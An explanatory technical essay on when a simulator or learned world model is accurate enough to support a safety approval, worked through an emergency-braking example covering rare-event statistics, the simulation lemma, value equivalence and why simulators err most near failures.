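# When a simulator is accurate enough for a safety decision: average accuracy, rare failures and exploitation by optimizers

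## What simulators are asked to decide

Engineers use simulators to judge whether a machine is safe before people depend on it. A simulator is any model, hand-built or learned, run in place of the real system to predict what would happen. Some simulators are a few equations for a braking car, while others are artificial streets with rendered pedestrians. A world model is a simulator learned from data. It predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action.

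A car's automatic emergency brake detects an obstacle with a camera, radar or laser scanner, predicts a collision in software, and brakes without the driver. Suppose an authority will approve the brake if it fails, meaning the car hits the obstacle, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergency stops. The authority has a simulator of the car and must decide how far to rely on it. Such a simulator mostly reproduces nominal behavior, which is what the system does in the ordinary conditions that make up most of its operation, such as a stop from moderate speed on dry asphalt behind a clearly visible car. Approval, however, depends on how the brake performs in stops outside those conditions.

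Engineers can compute a safety margin, g, for any simulated or real stop. It is the distance left between bumper and obstacle once the car has come to rest, or the shortfall, written as a negative number, if the car needed more road than it had. More generally, a safety margin, also called the limit state function, is any number that is negative exactly when the run is a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes such margins for robots, cars and aircraft. The closest distance between two vehicles often serves as the margin, and for aircraft a failure can mean coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Unlike a pass or fail result, a margin also shows how close a successful run came to failing.

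The failure probability is the probability, over the conditions the system will meet, that g is negative. It depends on what the car does in each condition (speed, road surface, light, the path of a pedestrian) and on how often each condition occurs, so the same brake can have different failure probabilities in Oslo and Dubai. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines it for automated vehicles as an average over driving scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs in operation.

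A quantity of interest is the number a decision depends on. For the authority, it is the failure probability per emergency stop. Counting per stop rather than per mile suits a device that acts only on demand. For the same reason, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) measures the reliability of such safety functions per decision. It also distinguishes missed interventions from needless ones. The limit of 1 in 10,000 covers only missed interventions, so needless ones, such as braking for a shadow, need their own number.

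A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023), the simulated test car follows a simple policy. It holds the set speed and brakes with constant force once the predicted closest distance to an obstacle falls below one car length.

### Why real trials alone seldom suffice

Without a simulator, the authority would have to stage emergency stops and count the failures. If the brake fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The authority would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

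Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 but warns that detecting zero events does not mean zero risk, which is also true of brakes. The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a general formula for other levels. At 99%, the brake would need about 46,000 trials without a failure.

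A brake with a true failure probability of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would pass this test of 30,000 stops without a failure only about 22% of the time. If the plan allows for one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the test needs about 47,000 stops. The trials also have to be independent draws from the conditions the car will meet. Thirty thousand repetitions with the same dummy on the same dry track give a tight bound for that dummy on that track, but hardly any information about a wet road at night.

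Whole vehicles need far more testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, puts the distance needed to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometers. A software change can require new evidence, and testing on public roads exposes other people to the failures the tests are meant to find.

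### Sampling error and model error

A simulator replaces the staged stops with computing time, but it still needs many runs. Arief (2025) notes in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* that a system with failure rate μ needs about 1/μ random runs before the first failure occurs. Ten thousand simulated stops of a brake exactly at the limit would yield about one collision, too few for a good estimate. More runs reduce sampling error, which comes from making too few runs, but they don't reduce model error, which is the difference between the simulator and reality.

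Zhao and colleagues separate the two with a line of algebra. Let S be the failure probability inside the simulator and R the failure probability in reality, and let s and r be the estimates of them from a finite number of simulated and real trials. Then

s − r = (s − S) + (S − R) + (R − r).

The outer terms are sampling errors, one from the simulated runs and one from the real trials. The middle term is the model error, which changes only if somebody changes the simulator.

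Their invented example shows how easily a reader can mistake one kind of error for the other. On the road, 500 scenarios produce 17 near-misses, or 3.4%. In a simulator the engineers have already improved once, 50,000 runs produce 1,415 near-misses, or 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That narrow interval is only for S, the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with a road rate, R, anywhere between roughly 1.8% and 5%. A hundred times as many simulator runs would make the interval for S ten times narrower but would not change S − R.

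Near-misses at 3% are common enough to count. If the event were instead a crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios contained no crash, and a simulator in which the car can never crash would then match the road results perfectly.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where the simulator is less demanding than reality and hides failures, from false alarms, where it produces failures that no real car would have. False alarms waste engineering time, but false confidence can put a car with dangerous brakes on the road. Repeating the simulation does not expose false confidence, because every run uses the same faulty tire model or omits the same weather.

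### Four uses of a simulator

Safety engineers run simulators for several purposes, and a model error that is harmless for one can invalidate the results of another. Corso and colleagues define three tasks. The simplest, falsification, is to find any sequence of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's steps combined with a patch of ice, that makes g negative. An algorithm can minimize g over successive runs until it falls below zero, rather than relying on random sampling to find a failure.

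A rough simulator can be good enough for falsification because engineers can check each failure it finds. The testing method in *SimFusion* (2026) relies on this by pairing a low-fidelity simulator with a high-fidelity one. The researchers confirmed every low-fidelity failure in the high-fidelity simulator because low-fidelity results may be unreliable. Schlichting and colleagues used an algorithm that learned which of 16 fidelity settings it could lower without changing the outcome, and the average time to find a failure fell by a factor of up to 18. But a search that finds no failures gives engineers nothing to check, and it may have found none because the simulator cannot produce them.

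A list of failures also doesn't give a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could find and repair many of these faults and barely change the probability of failure.

The second task is to find the most likely failure, which is the most probable disturbance sequence that makes g negative. A search for any failure may return an improbable one, such as a pedestrian who sprints, freezes and then runs backwards into the car's path. The most likely failure is a better guide to what needs repair, but finding it requires a simulator that also ranks the failing conditions correctly by how often they occur.

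The third task is estimating the failure probability, which the authority needs for its decision. This means adding up the probability of every condition in which g is negative. Search methods are poorly suited to this because they tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports. A method that maps the whole distribution of failures, however, also finds individual failures and can identify the most likely one, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out. Estimating the probability requires a simulator that places the boundary between stopping and crashing correctly wherever the car is at all likely to come near it, and that also gets the frequencies right.

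Engineers also use simulators to train a policy or to choose among several. Arief raises the possibility of training the agent on the failures that validation finds, so that it improves on those cases. Training carries a risk that the other uses do not, because an optimizer tries many policies and keeps the one with the best simulated score, and that score can come from an error in the simulator (simulator exploitation).

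### Accurate for which decision

A simulator's fidelity depends on the real system it represents, the quantity it predicts and the decision it informs. The claim "this simulator is accurate" leaves the real system implicit, and it is incomplete until someone specifies the quantity and the decision.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defends a similar view of scientific models in general but includes even more factors. On her view, a model is adequate for a purpose only in relation to a target, a user, a method, background circumstances and a goal, taken together. One of her examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center would use to predict whether the water at particular points on the coast will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. Errors in the predicted height do not matter for this purpose unless they move the prediction across that level.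 Parker also explains that a good record can mislead, because people who take a fit with past observations as confirming "the model" go on to trust its other results, including results that its simplifications do not support.

What counts as accurate also depends on the choice of real system. Schlichting and colleagues observe that a vehicle without cameras needs no rendered images. For a vehicle with cameras, realistic images are not enough. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) proposes checking whether the driving software bases its decisions on the same features of the real image and the synthetic one. In 2,126 matched pairs, this test revealed discrepancies that comparing the software's outputs had missed.

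A simulator has decision-relevant fidelity when it estimates the quantity of interest accurately enough that its remaining error would not change the decision. Suppose the authority has good reason to believe that its simulator misstates the failure probability by a factor of ten at most. If the simulated figure is 1 in 1,000,000, the real one is no worse than 1 in 100,000 and the brake passes. If the simulated figure is 1 in 30,000, the real one could be as bad as 1 in 3,000, and the same simulator is useless for the decision. The direction of the error also matters, because a simulator that only ever exaggerates the danger can still support an approval. Justifying the factor of ten is the hard part. Close agreement on ordinary stops is not enough, because a simulator with a small average error in stopping distance can still have a large error in the failure probability.

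Careful users of a simulator state which decision it is meant to support. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests whether checks on speed and closing rate might expose a hostile drone boat disguised as an ordinary vessel. The tests use recorded ship tracks with synthetic attack runs added at the end. The paper treats this simulation as adequate for comparing the checks and choosing which conditions deserve a more realistic test. It does not estimate the probability of detecting a real attack or present its results as grounds for deployment.

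*Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a protocol from Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for consumers, has allowed carmakers since January 2026 to use simulation as part of the evidence for a rating. For emergency braking behind another vehicle, simulation and physical test must agree to within 0.2 seconds in brake timing, 1 meter in remaining distance and 1 meter per second in the speed of any impact. The protocol still marks these three values as provisional. At least 75% of Euro NCAP's own check tests in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria.

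That standard is sensible for predicting how a car will do in a defined set of tests, but it would not serve the authority with its limit of 1 in 10,000. An error of 1 meter can turn a stop into a collision, and up to a quarter of the checks may miss the criteria altogether. Carmakers may also assume perfect perception, so that the simulation treats every object in the sensors' idealized field of view as certainly present. Such a simulation will never reproduce a camera overlooking a pedestrian against a low sun, however many times it is run.

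## Why a small average error can hide a large error in failure probability

Suppose the authority's simulator has run enough emergency stops to make sampling error negligible. The margin between bumper and obstacle is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 meters and a standard deviation of 2.5 meters. A collision happens when the margin falls to zero, which is four standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. On these figures, the brake meets the limit of 1 in 10,000.

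Suppose also that the simulator reproduces 99.9% of real stops exactly, and that the other 0.1% happen on ice, which its builders left out. On ice the standard deviation is still 2.5 meters but the mean margin is only 2 meters, so about 21% of icy stops end in a collision. The real failure probability is

0.999 × 0.0000317 + 0.001 × 0.212 ≈ 0.00024,

or about 1 in 4,100. That is 7.7 times the simulated figure and more than twice the limit. The authority would approve a brake that it should reject, and about 87% of the collisions would happen on ice.

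Ordinary comparisons would barely detect the problem. The icy stops lower the real mean margin by 8 millimeters, to 9.992 meters, and raise the standard deviation by about 0.5%. The authority would need about 390,000 real stops to tell that difference in means from chance, the number at which 8 millimeters equals two standard errors of the mean. A direct test of the limit takes 30,000 stops, about seven of which would have ended in a collision. Euro NCAP's tolerance of 1 meter in remaining distance would not reveal the problem either, because the simulator meets it in 999 out of 1,000 stops.

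Recalibration would hardly help. If engineers matched the simulator's mean and standard deviation to reality exactly but kept the bell curve, it would predict a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, still too low by a factor of seven. The icy stops form a small second hump near zero, and the mean and standard deviation of all stops contain almost no information about it.

### The same bias matters more further out

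A simulator can also include every condition but be slightly wrong in all of them. Suppose there is no ice and the simulator overstates every margin by 0.5 meters, a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect on the failure probability depends on how far the average stop is from a collision.

| Simulated mean margin | Simulated failure probability | Real failure probability | Ratio | Bias that would double the failure probability |
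|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m (2 standard deviations) | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.6 | 0.78 m |
| 10 m (4 standard deviations) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 0.42 m |
| 12.5 m (5 standard deviations) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 | 0.34 m |

The ratio grows because the bell curve falls by a larger factor with each standard deviation from its center. Moving a boundary at k standard deviations inwards by δ standard deviations multiplies the curve's height at the boundary by e^(kδ − δ²/2). With δ = 0.2, that factor is about 1.5 at two standard deviations and 2.7 at five, close to the ratios in the table.

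With a constant bias, simulator and road will agree less well on collisions than on near-misses, so engineers should not assume from a near-miss validation test that collisions agree equally well. In the 10-meter case the decision is still correct, because the real failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ is under the limit. The bias would have to reach 0.70 meters before that probability rose to 1 in 10,000.

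*Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error in failure probability for models that solve physical equations on a grid, such as models of groundwater carrying particles away from a radioactive waste repository. It bounds the relative error because the absolute error is of limited interest when the probability is small. An estimate of zero for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an absolute error of only 0.0001. The simplest version of the result assumes that the margin depends linearly on normally distributed inputs, and that the simulator never understates the margin and overstates it by at most a fixed amount. The relative error in the failure probability is then at most that amount multiplied by β + 2/β + 1/β³, where β is the distance from the mean to failure, and both β and the overstatement are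 measured in standard deviations. The multiplier is about 3.1 when β is 2 and 5.4 when β is 5.

That is a mild penalty for rarity, but the result requires the error to be capped in every condition. The simulator without ice has no useful cap because its error averages 8 meters when the road freezes.

### Failure is a yes-or-no function of the margin

The failure probability depends only on the sign of the margin. If a car stops with 12 meters to spare and the simulator predicts 9, the 3-meter error doesn't change the outcome. If the car needed 5 more millimeters to avoid hitting an obstacle and the simulator predicts that it stops with 5 millimeters to spare, a 1-centimeter error turns a collision into a predicted success. The average error depends on the sizes of the errors, but not on whether they change the sign of the margin.

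*Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) gives two extreme counterexamples to the idea that a small average error guarantees an accurate failure probability. The paper is about surrogate models, which are fast formulas that engineers fit to a slow computation and then sample in its place, but the same logic applies to any simulator.

In one counterexample, failure means a negative margin, and the true margin is exactly 0 in every condition, so the true failure probability is 0. The surrogate predicts a margin of −1/N in every condition, where N can be arbitrarily large. With N equal to a million, the surrogate is wrong by only a millionth, but it still predicts failure every time. Its estimate of the failure probability is 1 for every N, so making the surrogate more accurate by increasing N never improves the estimate. If the surrogate's predictions instead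 follow a sine wave of height 1/N around zero, the estimate is about 1/2.

The other counterexample has a single input, Z, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The true margin is −1 when Z is negative and 0 when Z is positive, so the failure probability is 1/2. Li and Xiu approximate this step with a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of smooth curves. The mean squared error shrinks towards zero as they add terms, but a sum of smooth curves always ripples on both sides of a jump. Where the true margin is 0, these small ripples make the approximation negative over about half of the positive range of Z. This adds about 1/4 to the estimated failure probability, which stays near 3/4 however many terms they use.

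Both examples give a large probability to a margin of exactly zero, which would be unusual for a real brake. Most real machines have no such concentration at zero, and for them the estimated failure probability converges to the true one as the simulator's average error shrinks to zero. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, therefore go too far for most machines when they describe sampling a surrogate directly as fundamentally flawed, however accurate the surrogate. But an engineer has one simulator with one average error, and cannot tell from that number alone how close the estimate is to the true failure probability.

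Booth and Renganathan (2025) give a less contrived example in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical interpolation method that also estimates its own uncertainty, as a surrogate for a smooth test function with two inputs and four separate failure regions. They fit it to 50 evaluations of the function, 30 of them chosen to find the edges of the failure regions. Along the slice they plot, the fitted curve follows the true one fairly well, but it still misclassifies some inputs near the edges. These errors bias the failure probability estimated from such a surrogate, and they found that further evaluations aimed at the edges soon stopped helping.

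The error in failure probability is limited when the simulator's error is capped in every condition and margins close to zero are unlikely. If the simulator is never wrong by more than 0.5 meters on any road, every real collision appears in the simulator as a stop with less than 0.5 meters to spare. The authority can count those stops instead of the simulated collisions. In the 10-meter example, their probability is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the authority can approve the brake without knowing anything more about the simulator's error.

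A cap on the average error is far weaker. If the average absolute error is e, then at most a fraction e/c of stops can have an error above c, because otherwise those stops alone would push the average past e. (Li and Xiu use a version of this inequality to justify their remedy, which reruns the expensive original wherever the surrogate's margin is close to zero.) The real failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the simulated margin is below c, plus e/c. With c = 0.4 meters, the first term is about 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, so e/c can be at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ if the sum is to stay within the limit of 1 in 10,000. To guarantee the limit this way, the average error in stopping distance would have to be below about 0.015 millimeters, which is more accurate than anyone can simulate or measure a car.

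### Stricter measures of fidelity

Engineers can require more of a simulator than a small average error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) compares four criteria for a good simulator, with a focus on agents that act over many steps. A state is everything relevant about the agent and its surroundings at one moment, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. The value of a policy is its average total score, usually with later points counting for less.

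Trajectory matching is the most demanding of the four. It requires the simulator to produce whole runs with nearly the same probabilities as reality, whichever policy is in control. Closeness can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Because a collision is one such event, the simulated and real failure probabilities can differ by no more than this distance. The authority's simulated figure is 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ below the limit, so a simulator within that distance of reality would be enough to show that the real failure probability does not exceed the limit. Dann and colleagues associate this criterion with the ideal of a "digital twin" and consider it infeasible when there are very many possible states.

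One-step matching compares only what happens next, given the current state and action. It is convenient because every recorded transition serves as a test. If a simulator closely matches the true environment at every state and action, its trajectories also match, with an error that grows with the length of the run. But people usually average the one-step errors over the states visited by some set of policies, and this average can hide large errors in rare conditions such as ice. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model written as code that agrees with the true environment to within 10⁻⁹ at every point checked. The code omits a rare mode of behavior, and planning with it captures essentially none of the reward available in the true environment.

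Policy-value matching requires that, for every policy in some class, the simulated value be within a tolerance ε of the real one. It doesn't require the simulator to predict states. This criterion comes closest to the authority's question, provided the score is the right one. If a run scores 1 when it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and later points count in full, the value of a policy is its failure probability. The tolerance then has to be below 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. A tolerance of 1%, excellent for most purposes, is far too loose here. Comparing percentages of safe stops also hides the error. The simulator without ice predicts that 99.997% of stops will be safe, and the real figure is 99.976%, so the two agree to within about 0.02% even though the failure probabilities differ by a factor of 7.7.

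Optimal-value matching requires only that a simulator get the best achievable value right. Dann and colleagues reject it as far too weak. In their example, a simulator of a row of slot machines could meet the criterion by giving the correct average payout for the best machine and nonsense for all the others. A brake simulator could likewise be right about the best possible braking policy and badly wrong about the one the carmaker has submitted for approval.

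Trajectory matching implies one-step matching, which implies policy-value matching, but the reverse implications generally fail. For example, a simulator can match every run of a driver who never goes onto gravel and still be completely wrong about how the car behaves on gravel. As a compromise, Dann and colleagues recommend measuring one-step error with more weight on the states that relevant policies visit and on the errors that affect those policies' value. They also train simulators against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value.

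### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma connects one-step accuracy to the outcome of a whole run. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on how agents can explore efficiently. The usual version is about value, but there is an equivalent for failures. Suppose that in every state the simulator's distribution over next states is within total variation distance d of the real one. Then the simulated and real probabilities of failing at some point during T steps differ by at most

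1 − (1 − d)^T, which is never more than T × d.

Suppose the simulator and the real system run side by side from the same state, with the same policy and with their chance events linked as closely as possible. Whenever they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − d, so they stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)^T. One can fail without the other only if they have separated, so their failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^T. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for any event that an observer could define over a run of fixed length. Their example is reaching a failure state within 100 steps.

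If a three-second stop is simulated in 100 steps of 30 milliseconds with d = 10⁻⁴, the simulator places 99.99% of the probability correctly at every step and in every state, which is very good by ordinary standards. The lemma still allows the real and simulated failure probabilities to differ by up to 0.00995, or about 1 in 100. The simulated failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore compatible with a real one of about 1%, a hundred times the limit.

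This bound can't be tightened in general, because some systems attain it. Lobel and Parr construct one with two states. In one version the agent stays in the good state forever, while in the other it moves to the bad state with probability d at each step and never leaves. A brake controller would behave this way if it froze once in every 10,000 steps, every freeze led to a collision, and the simulated controller never froze. The simulator would predict no collisions from freezing, but the real car would crash in about 1% of stops.

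Older versions of the lemma let errors accumulate without limit, so their bound on the amount of misplaced probability could exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr's bound never does, but the improvement is tiny for rare failures. In the braking example, their version lowers the bound from 0.01 to 0.00995.

Most simulators will do better than the worst case. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025), which studies systems that jump between states at random times, finds that a bound of this type approaches 1 exponentially fast as the time allowed increases, while the difference it bounds is usually much smaller. One reason is that runs add no further error once they reach the target state, which the bound ignores. One-step errors can also cancel if some make failure more likely and others make it less likely. But the authority would need separate evidence that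 its own simulator does better than the worst case.

For the lemma alone to justify approval, the simulator would need a d of at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷, because the margin of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ has to cover 100 steps. Confirming this by observation would be impractical, and harder than staging 30,000 real stops. By the rule of three, ruling out a single omitted outcome with that probability would take more than 4 million transitions from the same state without seeing the outcome, and there are a great many states to check.

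*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a more forgiving version of the lemma. Its error bound uses the average one-step distance over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so a state that comes up once in a thousand runs can have a much larger error than a common one. For example, if the simulator's only mistake is to give ice a probability of 0 instead of 0.001 when it draws the road surface at the start of a run, the lemma bounds the difference in failure probability by 0.001. This bound is much tighter than multiplying by 100 steps, but it is still ten times the limit. The actual difference is about 0.0002.

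### Inaccurate simulators that are good enough

Conversely, a simulator can do badly on average and still support the right decision. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static cannot predict what a camera in the room will record, so it scores poorly on trajectory matching. But if the static has no effect on the agent's task, the simulator still gives the correct value for every policy, and training it to predict the static would waste its capacity.

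Shop windows are an irrelevant detail for a brake that relies on radar. But a camera might mistake a reflection in one for a pedestrian, so engineers need evidence that such a detail doesn't matter before they leave it out of the simulator.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of v at the next state:

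(updated v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. They may disagree about everything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can disregard aspects of the environment that have nothing to do with the task.

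The definition can be adapted to failure probability. Let v_k(s) be the real probability of a collision within the next k steps, starting from state s, with the brake's policy in control. If s is not already a collision, v_{k+1}(s) is the average of v_k over the possible next states. A simulator that gets this average right for every k from 0 to 99 gives exactly the right failure probability over 100 steps. It can get the trees, the sky and even the speeds wrong, as long as those errors do not change the averages.

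Grimm and colleagues also show how much freedom value equivalence leaves in choosing a model. With ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers. Requiring value equivalence for two sufficiently different policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of them free. With ten independent functions, only the true model is equivalent. So a simulator for one narrow purpose can be much simpler than reality, but each added purpose limits how much it can be simplified.

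They also prove that training for predictive accuracy can lead to a worse model for the task. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, chooses the model that makes the recorded data most probable. When no model in the available family is perfect, it may choose one that is only approximately right for the task even though another is exactly value equivalent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that average likelihood or reconstruction error can improve while a safety-relevant decision gets worse. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares world models with similar overall error in controlled experiments and concludes that the decision-relevant part of the error predicts how well an agent plans.

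However, value equivalence is circular as a test for approval. To check it for the functions v_k, the authority would need to know the real probability of a collision from each state, which is what it wants to learn from the simulator. Equivalence also covers only the policies in the chosen set. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes that evaluators declare those policies, along with the values and outcomes that matter, in a "decision contract". If the carmaker then updates the braking software, the new policy may fall outside the contract.

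A simulator that errs toward caution is easier to use. Suppose the real brake has a mean margin of 10 meters and never encounters icy roads, and the simulator understates every margin by 0.5 meters. Its average error is 500 millimeters, more than 60 times the 8 millimeters produced by omitting ice. It gives a failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the authority correctly approves the brake. If the simulator understated every margin by a full meter, it would give about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the authority would reject a good brake. This false alarm could lead to deaths if it delayed a brake that would have prevented crashes.

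The simulator has to be pessimistic in the conditions where the car might crash, not just on average. A simulator that omits ice and understates every dry-road margin by 0.5 meters would be pessimistic on average and in 99.9% of stops. But it would still give a failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, when the real one is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

### Whether a good enough simulator is good for everything

One could object that these concerns apply only to mediocre simulators. If a simulator keeps improving, its average accuracy and its accuracy for any particular decision should eventually become the same, so one simulator should serve every purpose.

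A simulator that matches reality exactly gives the right answer to every question, and only the true model is value equivalent for all policies and all functions. Some evidence suggests that broad competence and accuracy also go together when the model is imperfect. Different world models can lead to identical values and identical best policies, but *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent trained on a rich enough set of goals comes to encode one particular model, which is accurate to the extent that the agent's value estimates are. The paper reports extracting such models from trained agents, even with very few goals, and finding a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its implicit model. This makes the hope of a general-purpose simulator more reasonable than the counterexamples alone suggest. But a correlation with overall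 performance mostly reflects common situations, and an agent that meets ice in one run out of a thousand can perform very well without knowing much about it.

The accuracy a simulator needs also depends on how low the failure probability must be. Suppose the limit were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, and the brake's mean margin were larger, about 14.5 meters, so that the simulated failure probability was again about a third of the limit. Under the old limit, the authority could ignore any single condition that occurred in fewer than 1 stop in 100,000, because it could add at most 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. That same addition could now be 1,000 times the limit. The one-step distance that the simulation lemma permits would shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the largest average error in stopping distance that still guarantees the right decision would fall from 0.015 millimeters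 to about a nanometer.

A cap on the error in every condition shrinks much more slowly as the limit on failure probability gets stricter. The authority could tolerate a simulator that overstated margins by up to 0.70 meters under the limit of 1 in 10,000, and by up to 0.49 meters under the limit of 1 in 100 million. This agrees with the analysis by Wagner and colleagues, in which the penalty for rarity grows only about as fast as the distance to failure. A simulator with a known worst-case error of half a meter could support decisions about extremely rare collisions, while one with an average error of a tenth of a millimeter might not support the original decision at 1 in 10,000. But to establish the worst-case error, engineers would have to know how wrong the simulator is on ice and in every other condition in which the car might crash, where they have the fewest real stops to compare.

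## Why simulators tend to be least accurate where failures occur

A simulator's errors tend to be concentrated near failures, so it tends to reproduce stops that end in a collision less accurately than other stops. There are four reasons for this. The builders may leave out a mechanism that matters only outside normal operation. They may misjudge how often dangerous conditions occur, especially in combination. They usually fit parameters to ordinary data, and a simulator learned from data may have had few extreme examples.

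### Mechanisms that normal operation never reveals

A braked tire turns slightly slower than the road passes beneath it. While this slip is small, the braking force grows in proportion to it, so a simple simulator can assume that the brakes deliver whatever deceleration is requested. But the force cannot exceed the road's grip. At that limit the tire is saturated, and pressing the brake harder only locks the wheel.

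Suppose the simulator omits saturation. For a gentle stop from 50 kilometers per hour, at 2.5 meters per second squared, it correctly predicts a braking distance of 39 meters on both dry and wet roads. An emergency stop calls for 9 meters per second squared, but if the wet road can supply a braking force of only half the car's weight, the car decelerates at just 4.9. The simulator predicts a braking distance of 10.7 meters, and the real car needs 19.7. Testing the simulator on gentle stops would not reveal this 9-meter error, however many were run.

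Simulators that leave out fracture or contact can also be accurate until one of these occurs. A mild steel rod stretches in proportion to the load up to a stress of about 250 megapascals, and a simulator that assumes proportionality is very accurate in that range. At 500 megapascals it predicts a stretch of 0.25%, but the real rod has already broken. Similarly, a robot arm simulator that omits contact forces can match every movement through open air and still be wrong as soon as the arm touches a table.

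The mechanism missing from a simulator is often the one that causes the failure, because engineers design machines to avoid dangerous conditions such as saturation, fracture and unintended contact. That keeps these mechanisms out of the data from normal operation, so someone who simplifies a simulator until it just fits those data will tend to remove them from the model. Weather models that solve physical equations have a similar problem. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out that the processes behind extreme weather may differ from those behind average weather.

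### Conditions that occur together

A simulator can model the physics of braking correctly and still misstate the probability of failure if it gets the frequency of dangerous conditions wrong. Engineers can often measure how common ice is and how common worn brakes are, but the combination is much harder to measure because it is so rare. Many simulators multiply the two frequencies, which assumes that ice and brake wear are independent.

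The earlier brake collides in about 21% of icy stops. Suppose that only 1 stop in 5,000 is icy, and that 1 brake in 200 is worn and responds 0.2 seconds late, which adds 3 meters to the stopping distance at 54 kilometers per hour. A worn brake then collides in 0.26% of ordinary stops and 66% of icy ones. If ice and wear are independent, they coincide in 1 stop in a million. The failure probability is then 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the authority approves the brake.

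But roads freeze in winter, when salt also corrodes brakes. If 40% of the brakes in icy stops are worn, the combination occurs 80 times as often and the failure probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. The overall frequencies of ice and worn brakes are unchanged, so checking each against records would not reveal the mistake.

Frequencies estimated from past data can also go out of date. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. A simulator of heat damage that samples summers from old temperature data would understate the risk even if it modeled the damage perfectly.

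### Parameters fitted to ordinary data

A simulator may include the right mechanism but use the wrong number for it. Suppose the friction coefficient of a brake pad is 0.40 when the pad is cool and 0.20 when it has overheated on a long descent, and 1 recorded stop in 1,000 involves a hot pad. An engineer who fits a single coefficient by least squares gets 0.3998, which is within 0.05% of the right value for cool pads but almost twice the right value for hot ones. If the data include no hot stops, a formula with constant friction and one with a steep drop at high temperature fit equally well.

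Weather models contain many such fitted formulas, called parametrizations, for processes too small for the model's grid. Messori and colleagues warn that a parametrization that works well in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

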